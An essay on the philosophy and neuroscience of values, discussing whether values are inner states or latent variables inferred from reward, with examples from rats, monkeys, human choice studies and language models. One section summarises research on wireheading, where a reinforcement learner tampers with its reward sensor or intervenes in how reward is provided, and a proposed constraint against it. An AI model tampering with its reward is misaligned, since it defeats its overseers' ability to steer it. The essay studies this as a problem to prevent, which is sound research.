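Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a dish called escamoles. A woman tries it, enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone tells her they are ant larvae. She pictures herself eating squirming insects, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of their value. When someone else tells her they are healthy, she raises it again. She needs no new reward signal to do this, because she already believes she values health. She then reflects that people may have an inborn aversion to putting insects in their mouths. Her disgust could come from that reflex regardless of what she values, so she partly reverses the earlier reduction.

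The last step is an ordinary inference that statisticians call explaining away. A wet pavement suggests that it rained, but less so once one learns that the sprinklers were on. With some invented numbers, suppose the woman starts with a probability of 0.30 that her values oppose eating the larvae. Independently of this, there is a 0.50 chance that she has the reflex. The probability of disgust is 0.9 if either is true and 0.1 if neither is. Before she knows about the reflex, the overall probability of disgust is

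0.30 · 0.9 + 0.70 · (0.50 · 0.9 + 0.50 · 0.1) = 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62.

After feeling disgust, she should raise the probability that her values oppose the dish to 0.27 / 0.62, or about 0.44. What she then learns about the reflex could change that probability considerably.

| What she knows | Probability that her values oppose eating the larvae |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| She felt disgust | 0.44 |
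| She felt disgust and has the reflex | 0.30 |
| She felt disgust and lacks the reflex | 0.79 |

The probability returns all the way to 0.30 because, in this example, someone with the reflex is equally likely to feel disgust whatever her values are. If having both causes raised the chance of disgust to 0.99, the probability would fall only to 0.32. That is closer to Wentworth and Lorell's story, in which she only partly reverses her estimate.

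The calculation assumes that the reflex and the value are separate. One reader asked how he was supposed to know that his inborn reactions *weren't* among his values. Calculating the probabilities can't settle this, because someone must first decide which causes of a reward count as values.

### An object on a screen

The second post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, discusses what beliefs about values refer to. One example is a television showing a strange object, a "squirgle", that a one-off piece of code has generated. No squirgle exists anywhere else in the world, but a viewer can recognise it when it reappears, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch she had missed. Harry Potter is similar. The printed words and the patterns in J. K. Rowling's brain are physical, but they don't refer to any actual boy. Readers can still know things about him and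 learn more from the next book. Wentworth and Lorell think human values are fictional in this sense, and that people learn about them through reward, as the viewer learns about the squirgle through the screen.

The squirgle counts as a thing because describing one object, seen many times, takes fewer bits than describing every image separately. Dennett applied the same test to his patterns of dots. Values pass it if a person's reward signals compress well as the product of one consistent valuation, and Wentworth and Lorell concede that the sceptic is right if the signals don't. They don't measure how well human rewards compress. Anyone measuring this would also have to rule out other regularities. For example, rewards that rise at mealtimes and fall late at night would compress well as a daily rhythm without revealing what the person cares about.

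In the post's account, values summarise rewards, not behaviour, and are implicitly involved in making decisions. This was the reply to a reader who thought the post shared his view that values are after-the-fact descriptions of why people behave as they do. A person picks the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over her uncertainty about her own values as well as about the world. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that moving abroad would be worth 10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she values home so much that it would be worth −20. The average is 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 20 = −2, so she should stay, or spend a month abroad first to find out which is true.

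This makes the account a hybrid. A person's *estimates* of her values are real inner states that help cause her choices, as a mentalist would expect. The values themselves are variables that explain her rewards, and they need not correspond to anything physical.

### Why an agent might leave its reward alone

Wentworth and Lorell add that people who treat reward as evidence have a way to avoid wireheading, which means tampering with one's own reward signal instead of achieving what the signal was supposed to indicate. They credit the idealised version of this idea to Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), whose running example is a program that gets a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise the reward it receives, so a sufficiently intelligent one will alter its sensor to report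 1 whatever happens on the board.

In value reinforcement learning, the agent instead tries to maximise an unknown utility function *u* and uses rewards to learn what it is. The agent takes an action *a*, which leads to a state *s*. Someone who knows the true utility function sends a reward equal to the utility of that state, but a tampered sensor may change the reward before the agent receives it as *r*. The agent has one set of beliefs, B, about which states and rewards to expect, and another, C, about which utility function is correct. It values an action at

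V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) · B(*r* | *s*) · C(*u* | *s*, *r*) · *u*(*s*),

summed over all states, rewards and utility functions.

Treating reward as evidence does not by itself remove the agent's incentive to tamper with it. When the agent receives reward *r* in state *s*, it discards every utility function that assigns *s* a different utility. The remaining functions all assign *s* utility *r*, so their average is also *r*, and the agent again prefers whichever action brings the highest reward.

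Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a small chess example. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the correct utility function, which assigns −1 to losing, and 1/3 to a perverse one, which assigns 1. Both functions assign 0 to the neutral position. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will receive a reward that only the perverse function can explain. This manufactured evidence will make the agent certain that losing, the easier goal, was good, so it values the plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

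Their solution is to restrict the agent to actions for which

B(*r* | *s*) = C(*r* | *s*)

for every reward *r* and every state *s* that might result. The left side is how likely the agent thinks it is to receive that reward. The right side is how likely it thinks it is, before receiving any reward, that the state really has that utility. With the sensor fixed at 1, the agent is certain to receive 1 after losing but gives only a 1/3 chance to the state being worth 1, so the plan is forbidden. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but it is worth only 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3. The agent therefore prefers the neutral position.

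Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the formula reduces to

V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) · C(*u*) · *u*(*s*).

The reward no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The proof uses the fact that an agent can't expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. The paper compares this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look gives a person no evidence about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk does. A self-deluding action would be like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while opening the door.

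They also tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with an intact sensor.

The theorem covers a single action and a single reward, and the designer must supply beliefs B and C that agree whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter also note that the agent could still tamper by accident. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists wireheading as one of several problems with reinforcement learners, along with badly specified reward functions and changes in the environment.

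Nothing suggests that human brains obey this restriction, and some people do take drugs for the rush. Wentworth and Lorell rely instead on a person's knowledge of what causes a reward. If a drug produces a rush in nearly everyone, whatever they care about, then she learns almost nothing about her values from feeling the rush, and has no reason to seek it for the sake of those values. Everitt and Hutter thought that giving their agent such knowledge would probably solve the problem, but feared that it would usually be too hard to specify how each state distorts the reward. A person has to learn this from experience and from other people, and she may get it wrong.

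### Changed values and changed beliefs

If values are like the object shown on a screen, either the values themselves or a person's beliefs about them can change. When one squirgle turns into another, the images before and after are best described as two objects. When a viewer first notices a feathery patch that was always there, only her beliefs have changed. Wentworth and Lorell give ageing and pregnancy as typical causes of a change in values, because the body starts to produce different rewards and keeps doing so. Their example of a changed belief is a man who thinks he values power, then finds that he is more squeamish than he expected about stepping on others to get it. On reflection, he realises that he would have felt this way at any earlier time.

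Comparing description lengths can help decide whether someone's values have changed. Suppose a woman goes to 200 parties and enjoys 90 of the first 100 but only 10 of the last 100. If we assume she has one fixed attitude to parties, she enjoys half of them, and recording which ones takes 200 bits. If we assume her attitude changed halfway through, each result takes about 0.47 bits on average and the date of the change takes about 7.6, for a total of about 101 bits. Stating a second attitude takes a few more, but the saving is large enough to say that her values changed. If she had enjoyed 60 of the first 100 and 50 of the last 100, assuming a change would save only about 1.5 bits on the results, which is less than the date alone would add.

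A reader of the first post rejected the idea that people discover their values. He said that when something he expected to love disappoints him, he learns about the thing, not about his values. He had never eaten escamoles and saw no sense in asking whether he had always liked them. In his view, someone who drops a teenage ideal has changed rather than found out what he always valued, much as wine changes when it matures in a barrel. The second post accepts that values can change but holds that people can also discover them. If the man has always enjoyed rich, nutty food and escamoles turn out to be rich and nutty, a single valuation describes his rewards before and after the meal. He has learned what escamoles taste like and that a value he already held applies to them.

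A third possible description of the woman at the parties is that she had a child halfway through and always valued company when she was well rested. This description has one constant value and a changing circumstance, and it may be shorter than the one with two attitudes. Whether her values changed therefore depends on which descriptions one compares and what one counts as part of her circumstances.

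### The salt-starved rats

A reader raised this problem by citing an experiment on rats. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted twelve rats with tubes that delivered liquid into their mouths. When one metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, the rats received a solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever with a different sound was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

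Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats two drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats went to it at once, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change noticeably, and they still ignored the third lever. Up to that point, the rats had always found salt that strong disgusting.

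Later that day, the rats received the strong salt solution again and mostly reacted with the mouth movements rats make to pleasant tastes. Several days afterwards, when their sodium had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the solution since the day of the test.

To explain this, Robinson and Berridge propose that the brain combines a memory of the salty taste with the body's current state. In simplified form, the lever's attraction is its learned value plus log κ, where κ rises with the need for salt. If the learned value is −2, the attraction is −2 when κ = 1 and about +1 when κ = 20. They contrast this with earlier experiments in which salt-starved rats did not perform actions they had learned would bring salt until they had tasted it again. The sudden change may therefore depend on a distinctive cue like the lever.

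The reader took the case to show that Wentworth and Lorell equate values with rewards. Salt was first unrewarding and then rewarding, but he found it more illuminating to say that the rats had valued a stable sodium level all along. The reply was that this also depends on compression. If the single valuation "keep sodium in balance" describes the rewards better than "dislikes salt" followed by "likes salt", then balance is the true value and it never changed. Otherwise, the rats' values changed.

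The single valuation seems better here. Suppose it takes 30 more bits to state than a simple dislike of salt, and each switch between liking and disliking takes 10 bits to record. The single valuation is then the shorter description after more than three switches, and it also predicts when the next switch will come. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) likewise models the interaction of taste and need by giving a learning agent a drive that tracks departures from balance. Reward-related brain activity also changes with need. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), salt lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level in the normal state, but raised it more than sugar did after sodium depletion.

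This value is also easier to defend as real than Harry Potter is, because hormones in the rat's body signal a lack of sodium. A mentalist could say that the compact description describes a real mechanism.

The experiment also raises a difficulty for the idea that values are learned from reward. Throughout training, the rats' experiences of salt had all been unpleasant. A learner that updated on those rewards would have expected to dislike salt, and because the rats had never lacked sodium, they had no evidence that they valued a stable level of it. Yet they wanted the lever as soon as they saw it again. Wentworth and Lorell can reply that the lever's appeal was a new reward signal, from which a more reflective animal could have learned. But in that case the inference came after the change in motivation and did not cause it.

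### Faults in the screen

People don't treat every reward as evidence of what they value. If the left half of a television screen suddenly turns blue, the viewer assumes the set is faulty because she knows televisions can fail this way. Wentworth and Lorell think people should similarly treat a drug rush as interference with their reward signals, not as evidence about their values.

The most persistent critic in the discussion doubted that anything could settle such cases. He described someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless while she is ill. She can say that the illness is disturbing her rewards, or that she values singing only when she is healthy, and both accounts fit everything she feels. The squirgle also has no original object to check against, so the blue half could be part of the picture. The same problem arises when people disagree about pornography, or about the philosopher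 Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person wonderful but unreal experiences.

The reply was that latent variables are often uncertain even given all the data. The temperature of an ideal gas determines how widely its particles' velocities vary. Someone who measures every velocity can estimate the temperature very closely but not exactly, even if nothing exists besides the gas. Temperature is still a useful concept. If two people with similar rewards disagree about the experience machine, the disagreement must come from their prior beliefs, which are somehow built into their bodies.

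However, the comparison with gas doesn't meet the objection. With 200 measured velocities, the typical error in the estimated temperature is about 10 per cent, and with 20,000 it is about 1 per cent. More data therefore helps. The two accounts of the singer give every possible reward signal the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × 1,

however long she observes herself. Simplicity doesn't help much either. If singing, food and friends all lose their appeal when she is ill, it is shorter to blame the illness once than to list each exception separately. But "illness weakens my rewards" and "illness weakens my values" are equally short. The situation resembles that of Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who could explain every action but could not separate goals from mistakes.

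Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe a similar ambiguity for machines. If people give an agent a large reward to show that something about the world pleases them, the agent may instead conclude that the sending of the reward pleased them. Cohen et al. point out that no observation can refute this conclusion.

It is hard to distinguish a change in values from interference with rewards. Pregnancy hormones and drugs both alter rewards chemically, but Wentworth and Lorell count the first as changing a woman's values and the second as interference. They mention that bodily changes act over a long time, but an addiction can last for decades. One reader suggested that the brain learns early which changes are legitimate, so that a teenager accepts new sexual desires as his own while a heroin addict rejects his craving. This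 describes how people make the distinction but doesn't show that they make it correctly.

Byrnes would say that where people draw this line depends on whether the thought of themselves pursuing the drug feels good or bad. The tired man in his example accepts the wish to go to bed as his own, but he may be tired because of an allergy pill, which interferes with his rewards as much as a drug would. According to the reply, Wentworth and Lorell's post is compatible with most of this. A person's model of the world includes herself, so she can assign one value to the drug and another to being someone who takes it.

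This reply treats the addict's bad feeling about themselves as another reward signal. But then it is unclear why the craving should misrepresent the addict's values while the shame reveals them. In Wentworth's example of a gay man whose society has taught him shame, Wentworth does the opposite and takes the attraction, not the shame, to show what the man values. Distinguishing the two cases requires a view about which causes distort rewards, and we can't get that view from the rewards themselves.

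### Who writes the fiction

Another reader was surprised that a post about Harry Potter never mentioned an author, since he couldn't make sense of a fictional character without one. He suggested that the author of human rewards is the nervous system, which the genome built and evolution shaped, and asked, in effect, whether Wentworth and Lorell had left this out to avoid a bleak conclusion. The reply was that the Harry Potter in Rowling's head may differ from the one in her books. The difference is probably small for a novel but much larger for evolution, which "wrote" values only indirectly, through genes and brains. When people talk about human values, they mean the ones that appear in their rewards, even if evolution selected for something else. A couple who use contraception because they enjoy sex and don't want children are not mistaken about their values just because sexual pleasure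 evolved through reproduction.

In another thought experiment, a man loses all his reward signals and receives a device that can program them back in. He could restore his excitement at solving problems and his disgust at eating insects, or invent new reactions. If he restored the old ones, he would be using his values to choose his rewards, which reverses the post's inference from rewards to values.

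The reply compared the brain to a messaging service that keeps its messages in a database and copies them to a faster but less reliable store. If someone wipes the database, engineers can refill it from the copies, but in normal operation the database is still the authoritative record. Similarly, the man's stored estimates of what he values would survive for a while and could guide him in restoring his rewards. A mind that had never had values or rewards would have no reason to choose one setting of the device over another.

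A mentalist can accept the whole comparison but draw a different conclusion. The stored estimates are inner states that last after the rewards are gone, and they lead the man to rebuild his old life instead of inventing a new one. On most mentalist accounts, that is enough to make them his values, even if he acquired them from reward.

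## Whether the brain computes values

If values are inner states, as mentalists hold, they should leave some trace in the brain. Neuroscientists have mostly looked for a signal that represents how much an option is worth to an animal or person at the moment of choice, which is narrower than a lasting value such as honesty. *Representations of Value in the Brain* traces this search to economics. If people compare all their options on a single scale, that scale should appear somewhere in the nervous system, so the first findings of brain activity that rose and fell with value caused excitement.

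### Monkeys choosing between drinks

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eye sockets, while monkeys chose between two drinks. The amounts on offer varied from trial to trial, so the researchers could work out an exchange rate from the monkey's choices. In one session, one unit of water was worth about 4.1 units of Kool-Aid to the monkey.

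With this rate, every offer has a value in units of Kool-Aid. The offers below are invented to show how it works.

| Offer | Value of the water | Value of the Kool-Aid | Expected choice | Value of the chosen drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 water or 2 Kool-Aid | 4.1 | 2 | Water | 4.1 |
| 1 water or 6 Kool-Aid | 4.1 | 6 | Kool-Aid | 6 |
| 2 water or 6 Kool-Aid | 8.2 | 6 | Water | 8.2 |

Activity varied with the type of offer in 54 per cent of the 931 recorded cells. Some cells followed the value of one of the drinks, as in the second or third column. Others followed which drink the monkey chose, and others followed the value of the chosen drink. Whether a drink appeared on the left or the right made no difference.

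The cells that follow chosen value are the mentalist's best evidence. They respond about equally to one unit of water and to four of Kool-Aid, which differ in taste and volume but are worth about the same to this monkey. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes related experiments in which smells signal different juices. After an animal has drunk its fill of one juice and wants it less, orbitofrontal neurons respond less to the smell that goes with it, even though the juice hasn't changed.

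Researchers disagree about whether these cells value each option separately. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported that a neuron responded strongly to a piece of apple when the alternative was cereal, which the monkey liked less, but not when the alternative was a raisin, which the monkey liked more. The response seemed to reflect a comparison between the two foods rather than the value of the apple alone. Using three juices, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007) that a cell's response to one juice usually did not depend on what else was available.

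The two results may be compatible if neurons adjust to the range of values they have recently encountered. Apple is at the top of the range in a block of trials with cereal and at the bottom in a block with raisins. A cell with a limited firing rate might therefore respond to apple differently in the two blocks, even if it represents the value of apple alone.

### Changing choices with an electric current

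Recordings can't show that a monkey chooses a drink *because* these cells are active. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues tested this by passing a current through the orbitofrontal cortex. Cells for different juices lie mixed together, so the researchers could not stimulate only the cells for one juice, but they found two ways around this problem.

In one experiment, monkeys saw two offers one after the other. A strong current (100 microamperes) during one offer made them more likely to choose the other. It also made their choices more variable, which suggests that it interfered with the valuation.

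The other experiment presented both offers at once, used a weaker current (50 microamperes), and relied on the way cells adjust their firing to the range of values recently offered. Suppose cells for either juice fire at up to 20 spikes per second, and recent offers have ranged in value from 0 to 10 for grape juice but only from 0 to 4 for apple. One extra spike per second then represents 0.5 units of value for grape but only 0.2 for apple. A current that adds four spikes per second to both raises the apparent value of grape by 2 and of apple by 0.8, so the monkey should choose grape more often. The monkeys' choices did shift towards the juice with the wider range.

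A later study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison of two offers without changing the value of either. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine, his university's medical school, that the same circuit probably underlies major decisions such as choosing a career or a spouse.

If the orbitofrontal cortex is necessary for such choices, switching it off should disrupt them, but the results from rodents conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced its inner part in rats and found no effect on their choices between goods, as they had previously found with the outer part. The silencing worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task, where each reward took more effort than the last.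 By contrast, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* found that silencing the outer part disrupted choices between juices. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum, deeper in the brain, for such choices.

Gardner and Gore both used rats, so a difference between species can't fully explain the conflict. The tasks differed, and perhaps a well-trained rat can choose in some of them without using the orbitofrontal cortex. If so, the region could still have a role in many choices, but this would be hard to reconcile with the idea that every choice based on preference depends on it.

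### A common scale in people

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so most human evidence comes from brain scans. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews studies in which activity in the striatum and in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes rose with the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one study, activity in part of the frontal region tracked the rate at which people were willing to trade money for the chance to look at attractive faces.

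We would expect this if the brain converts different goods into a common currency. But each point in a scan averages over many thousands of neurons. If a region contains one group of cells for money and another for faces, both rewards will make the region more active, even if nothing in it puts them on the same scale. The exchange-rate result is harder to explain this way because it depends on how people compare money with faces.

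Scans also don't show that the activity affects choices, but evidence from brain damage helps to test this. *Economic and social values in the brain* notes that researchers have long linked damage to the lower middle frontal region with apathy, indecision and poor economic decisions. It also distinguishes the value a person experiences when she receives a reward, the value she learns to anticipate, and the value that guides her decision. A region that is active in a study of one kind of value need not be involved in the other two.

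### What else the cells might track

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally uses values, which they define narrowly as single numbers for how much each option is worth, on a scale that applies to every kind of good. They allow that people can calculate such numbers when they need to, but think most choices don't require them. For example, someone choosing between an orange and a car can ask whether she is thirsty or needs to go somewhere.

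Their main objection to the recordings is that many other things change along with value. An animal pays more attention to a better reward, is more aroused by it and moves more vigorously to get it. The cells might also represent which reward is coming rather than its value. If an experiment uses only three rewards, some such cells will by chance respond most to the best and least to the worst, others will do the opposite, and many will show no relation to value. Researchers find roughly this pattern.

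This explanation works well for experiments with a few fixed rewards. It works less well for Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's experiment, in which monkeys chose among many combinations of juice type and amount, and the chosen-value cells followed an exchange rate between juices that differed from monkey to monkey. The change in cells' responses after an animal drinks its fill also counts against the idea that they encode only a reward's identity, though a sated animal presumably pays less attention too.

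Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value as a quantity, their response to two pictures that each signal 0.1 millilitres of juice should match their response to a different picture that signals 0.2. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this with new combinations of pictures. They also suggest changing people's preferences without changing what the options are worth, for example by showing one option more often, and checking whether neural activity changes with the preference or stays tied to the worth. In existing studies, activity in regions linked to value changes with such preferences, which Hayden and Niv count against the value theory.

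That conclusion assumes that the option's worth stayed the same. A mentalist can say that seeing a snack more often made the person want it more, so its value to her rose and the neurons tracked the increase. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that researchers infer value from preference and so have no independent measurement that could show a difference between the two. But this makes it as hard to prove that the neurons do not represent value as to prove that they do.

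Hayden and Niv don't discuss the 2020 stimulation experiments, which are difficult to reconcile with the idea that the cells' activity merely accompanies choice. But the experiments don't establish a universal scale, because the same bias could appear if the cells represented the strength of the monkey's tendency to take each juice and adjusted to a range in the same way.

### Choosing without calculating values

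*Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) arranges theories of choice along a spectrum. In theories at one end, the brain values each option independently and picks the one with the highest value. In the middle, it calculates values that depend on the other options. At the other end, it calculates no values and only compares options, much as a pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier but not what either weighs.

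One theory of this last kind is decision by sampling. A person compares an amount with others that come to mind and counts how many are smaller. Suppose she remembers sums of £2, £5, £8, £10, £20, £50, £100 and £500. A prize of £15 is larger than four of them, £30 is larger than five, and £60 is larger than six. Each doubling raises the count by only one, so extra money seems to matter less and less, as economists have long observed. She has no utility function for money. The pattern arises because people encounter small sums more often than large ones.

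Such theories readily explain why judgements depend on context and why Tremblay and Schultz's neurons responded to apple as they did. Responses that don't depend on the alternative are harder for them to explain. Vlaev and colleagues point out that comparisons give stable results when people keep comparing with the same things, so a monkey that judges each juice against its memory of all three might respond consistently to each one. However, its brain would need to count how many comparisons each juice won, and a cell that fired more with each win would look much like a value cell.

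Hayden and Niv favour the view that the brain learns what to do without learning what each option is worth. Their example is an algorithm called actor-critic. One part, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect in a situation. The other part, the actor, chooses actions, and becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the estimate and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always choosing the third, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses as well as possible, but its weights don't show that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third.

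They support this with a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which option in one pair won money more often, and which option in another pair lost money less often. When they later chose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to pick the losing one. They had learned to prefer it to its partner, which is what an actor would learn. But the same result could arise if people stored values relative to the average in each setting, so that an option seemed good if it lost money less often than its partner. Palminteri's team itself described the finding as an effect of context on value signals.

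The actor-critic algorithm also doesn't remove values completely. The critic has to add up rewards of different kinds, such as food and rest, which requires a common measure of reward. Hayden and Niv grant that theories of reinforcement learning assume such a measure, though not one with all the properties economists want.

Habits provide a more limited case. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued in 2019 that an action can become habitual through repetition alone, whether or not it brings a reward. If a habit's strength starts at 0 and each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining gap to its maximum of 1, its strength is 0.65 after ten repetitions and 0.96 after thirty. Habit strength explains why Adams's extensively trained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer liked, without assuming that they still valued the food or the pressing. It doesn't explain why the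 rats with less training stopped. For that, the model has a separate, goal-directed part that uses information about rewards.

### Prices that depend on the question

If the brain looked up a stored value whenever a person chose or named a price, different ways of asking should give the same answer. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that they don't. They used pairs of bets like these:

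- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise a loss of $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise a loss of $1.50.

The safer bet and the long shot are both worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but ask for more money to part with the long shot. In one experiment with 173 students, 73 per cent put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. This is probably because people naming a price start from the sum they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, but give the odds more weight when choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct preferences when asked for them.

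In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product for that much. They then stated the most they would pay for each. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the highest fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet every fifth offered more on average for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. The researchers called this "coherent arbitrariness", because the prices were arbitrary but the differences between them made sense.

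The size of the effect is uncertain. When Drew Fudenberg and colleagues tried the same manipulation in 2012, they found only very weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and none for lotteries.

Context also affects valuations in studies that don't use random numbers. Vlaev and colleagues describe a study in which people judged what a 50 per cent chance of £200 was worth. When the possible answers were £40, £50, £60 and £70, most chose £60. When they ran from £90 to £120, most chose £100. Someone who valued the bet at £60 should have picked £90 from the higher list, as the closest answer. In another study, people received an electric shock and then said how much of their cash in hand they would pay to avoid fifteen more. They offered more for the same pain when recent shocks had been milder. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that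 monkeys choosing between juices are less accurate when the offers come one after the other, and that the order biases their choices.

These results are strong evidence against a stored list of prices, but much weaker evidence against a value signal, because the brain could calculate a new value each time from the question, the person's needs and whatever she happens to remember. The results also don't show that people lack lasting preferences. Ariely's students may have always preferred a keyboard to a trackball without having a fixed idea of what the keyboard was worth to them in dollars.

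### Needs and words

Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield suggested in 2019 that value comes from an animal's distance to its goals. On this view the brain keeps track of where the body is and where it should be on several dimensions, such as water and energy, and an option is valuable if it brings the two closer together. One can write the distance as

D = √(Σ (g_i − x_i)²),

where g_i is the set point on dimension *i* and x_i is the current state. Suppose a woman is 6 units short of water and 2 short of food, so D = √40 ≈ 6.3. A sandwich that removes the shortage of food reduces D to 6, a gain of only 0.3. If she first drinks enough to remove her thirst, D falls to 2, and the same sandwich is now worth 2. Nothing has changed in her set points.

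As with the salt-starved rats, the value of a thing changes while something underlying it, here the set points, stays constant. Hayden and Niv can therefore say that the brain holds no fixed value for a sandwich, and a mentalist can point to the set points as lasting inner states. The idea is harder to extend beyond bodily needs. A person can be short of water, but it is less clear what it would mean to be short of honesty, or how much would be enough.

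Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, proposes a different source for values of that sort. He observes that the brain's basic rewards are strong when people are hungry or in danger but give little guidance once they are fed and safe. People then take their goals from concepts in their model of the world. In his view, human values are mainly linguistic concepts of this kind, such as "justice" or "loyalty". The outer layers of the brain acquire them largely by learning to predict language, much as a language model does. These concepts get their meaning from their associations with other concepts.

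A concept doesn't motivate behaviour by itself. Millidge thinks values become tied to behaviour partly through reward, as when a parent praises a child for owning up, and partly through imitation of what others do and approve of. When a person deliberates, the front of the brain repeatedly retrieves these concepts and uses them to guide her planning. If a value is only weakly tied to her behaviour, she may sincerely profess it but seldom act on it. The account also explains why a conversation or a book can change someone's values even when her bodily needs stay the same, and why her values may contradict one another.

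Millidge describes the proposal as speculative and expects many of the details to be wrong. It seems least plausible for attachments that don't need words, such as a toddler's love for her mother. Studying people who lose most of their language after a stroke would test it. If they still treated others as honestly and loyally as before, that would suggest that language helped to form these values but isn't needed to maintain them.

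In Millidge's account, a value is a concept in a model that a person uses to understand the world and herself. It is also a physical structure in her brain that affects what she does, though it may describe her behaviour quite badly.

### Momentary signals and lasting values

The experiments on juice concern a signal that lasts a few seconds. Evidence for that signal is not automatically evidence for a value like honesty, which is supposed to last for years and to affect what a person does with a found wallet, a tax return and a friend's awkward question.

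Suppose the orbitofrontal cortex does calculate how much every option is worth. When a woman finds a wallet, it assigns a higher value to returning the wallet than to keeping it, but this doesn't explain why. She may have a lasting concern for honesty that raises the value of every honest option. Or she may have learned, on separate occasions and for separate reasons, to return wallets, fill in tax forms correctly and answer friends frankly. In that case her brain contains real momentary values, but "honesty" is only a variable in other people's model of her, and perhaps in her own. Padoa-Schioppa extends his findings to careers and marriages, but his claim is about the mechanism that compares options and doesn't explain what makes one career seem better than another.

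Even if Hayden and Niv are right that the brain has no common scale, the woman could still have a single, lasting state that makes her honest. It might work as a rule that removes dishonest options before she compares anything, so that she never asks how much money would outweigh a lie. Dietrich and List's case for mentalism would still hold, since it requires states that play the role of preferences, not numbers on a scale.

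To find out whether honesty is one thing or many, researchers would have to change it in one setting and look for effects in others. If a woman became stricter about her expense claims after a scandal at work, and then also stopped flattering her friends and started declaring her cash income, that would suggest a common cause. If only her expense claims changed, that would suggest a habit specific to them. Recording a choice between two juices, however precisely, can't distinguish these possibilities.

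## Tests of the accounts on language models

Nobody can make a woman stricter about her expenses on demand and then check whether she stops flattering her friends, but researchers can run similar experiments on language models. These are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train them further to act as helpful assistants. Researchers can offer a model the same choice thousands of times, each time in a new conversation, so its earlier answers can't influence later ones. They can record and alter its internal activity. They can also train it on choices that follow a rule they wrote, and then compare the preferences it reports with that rule.

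### Whether an AI "truly" cares

People who work on AI safety often worry that a system might imitate human values without truly caring about them. In 2025 Beren Millidge tentatively suggested dropping this way of talking and speaking only of reward functions, which score what has happened, value functions, which estimate how much reward a situation will lead to, and the resulting behaviour. Asking whether an AI truly cares reminds him of asking whether a language model truly understands, because no obvious experiment would settle either question. He suspects that people deny machines real wants because they can see how the machines work but not how their own minds work.

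Millidge calls this behaviourism, but it is much milder than the economists' kind. Gul and Pesendorfer excluded everything inside the agent from their theory, whereas Millidge wants researchers to look inside the networks that compute reward and value and test them on many inputs. A mentalist could accept nearly all of this, because those networks contain inner states that help cause behaviour.

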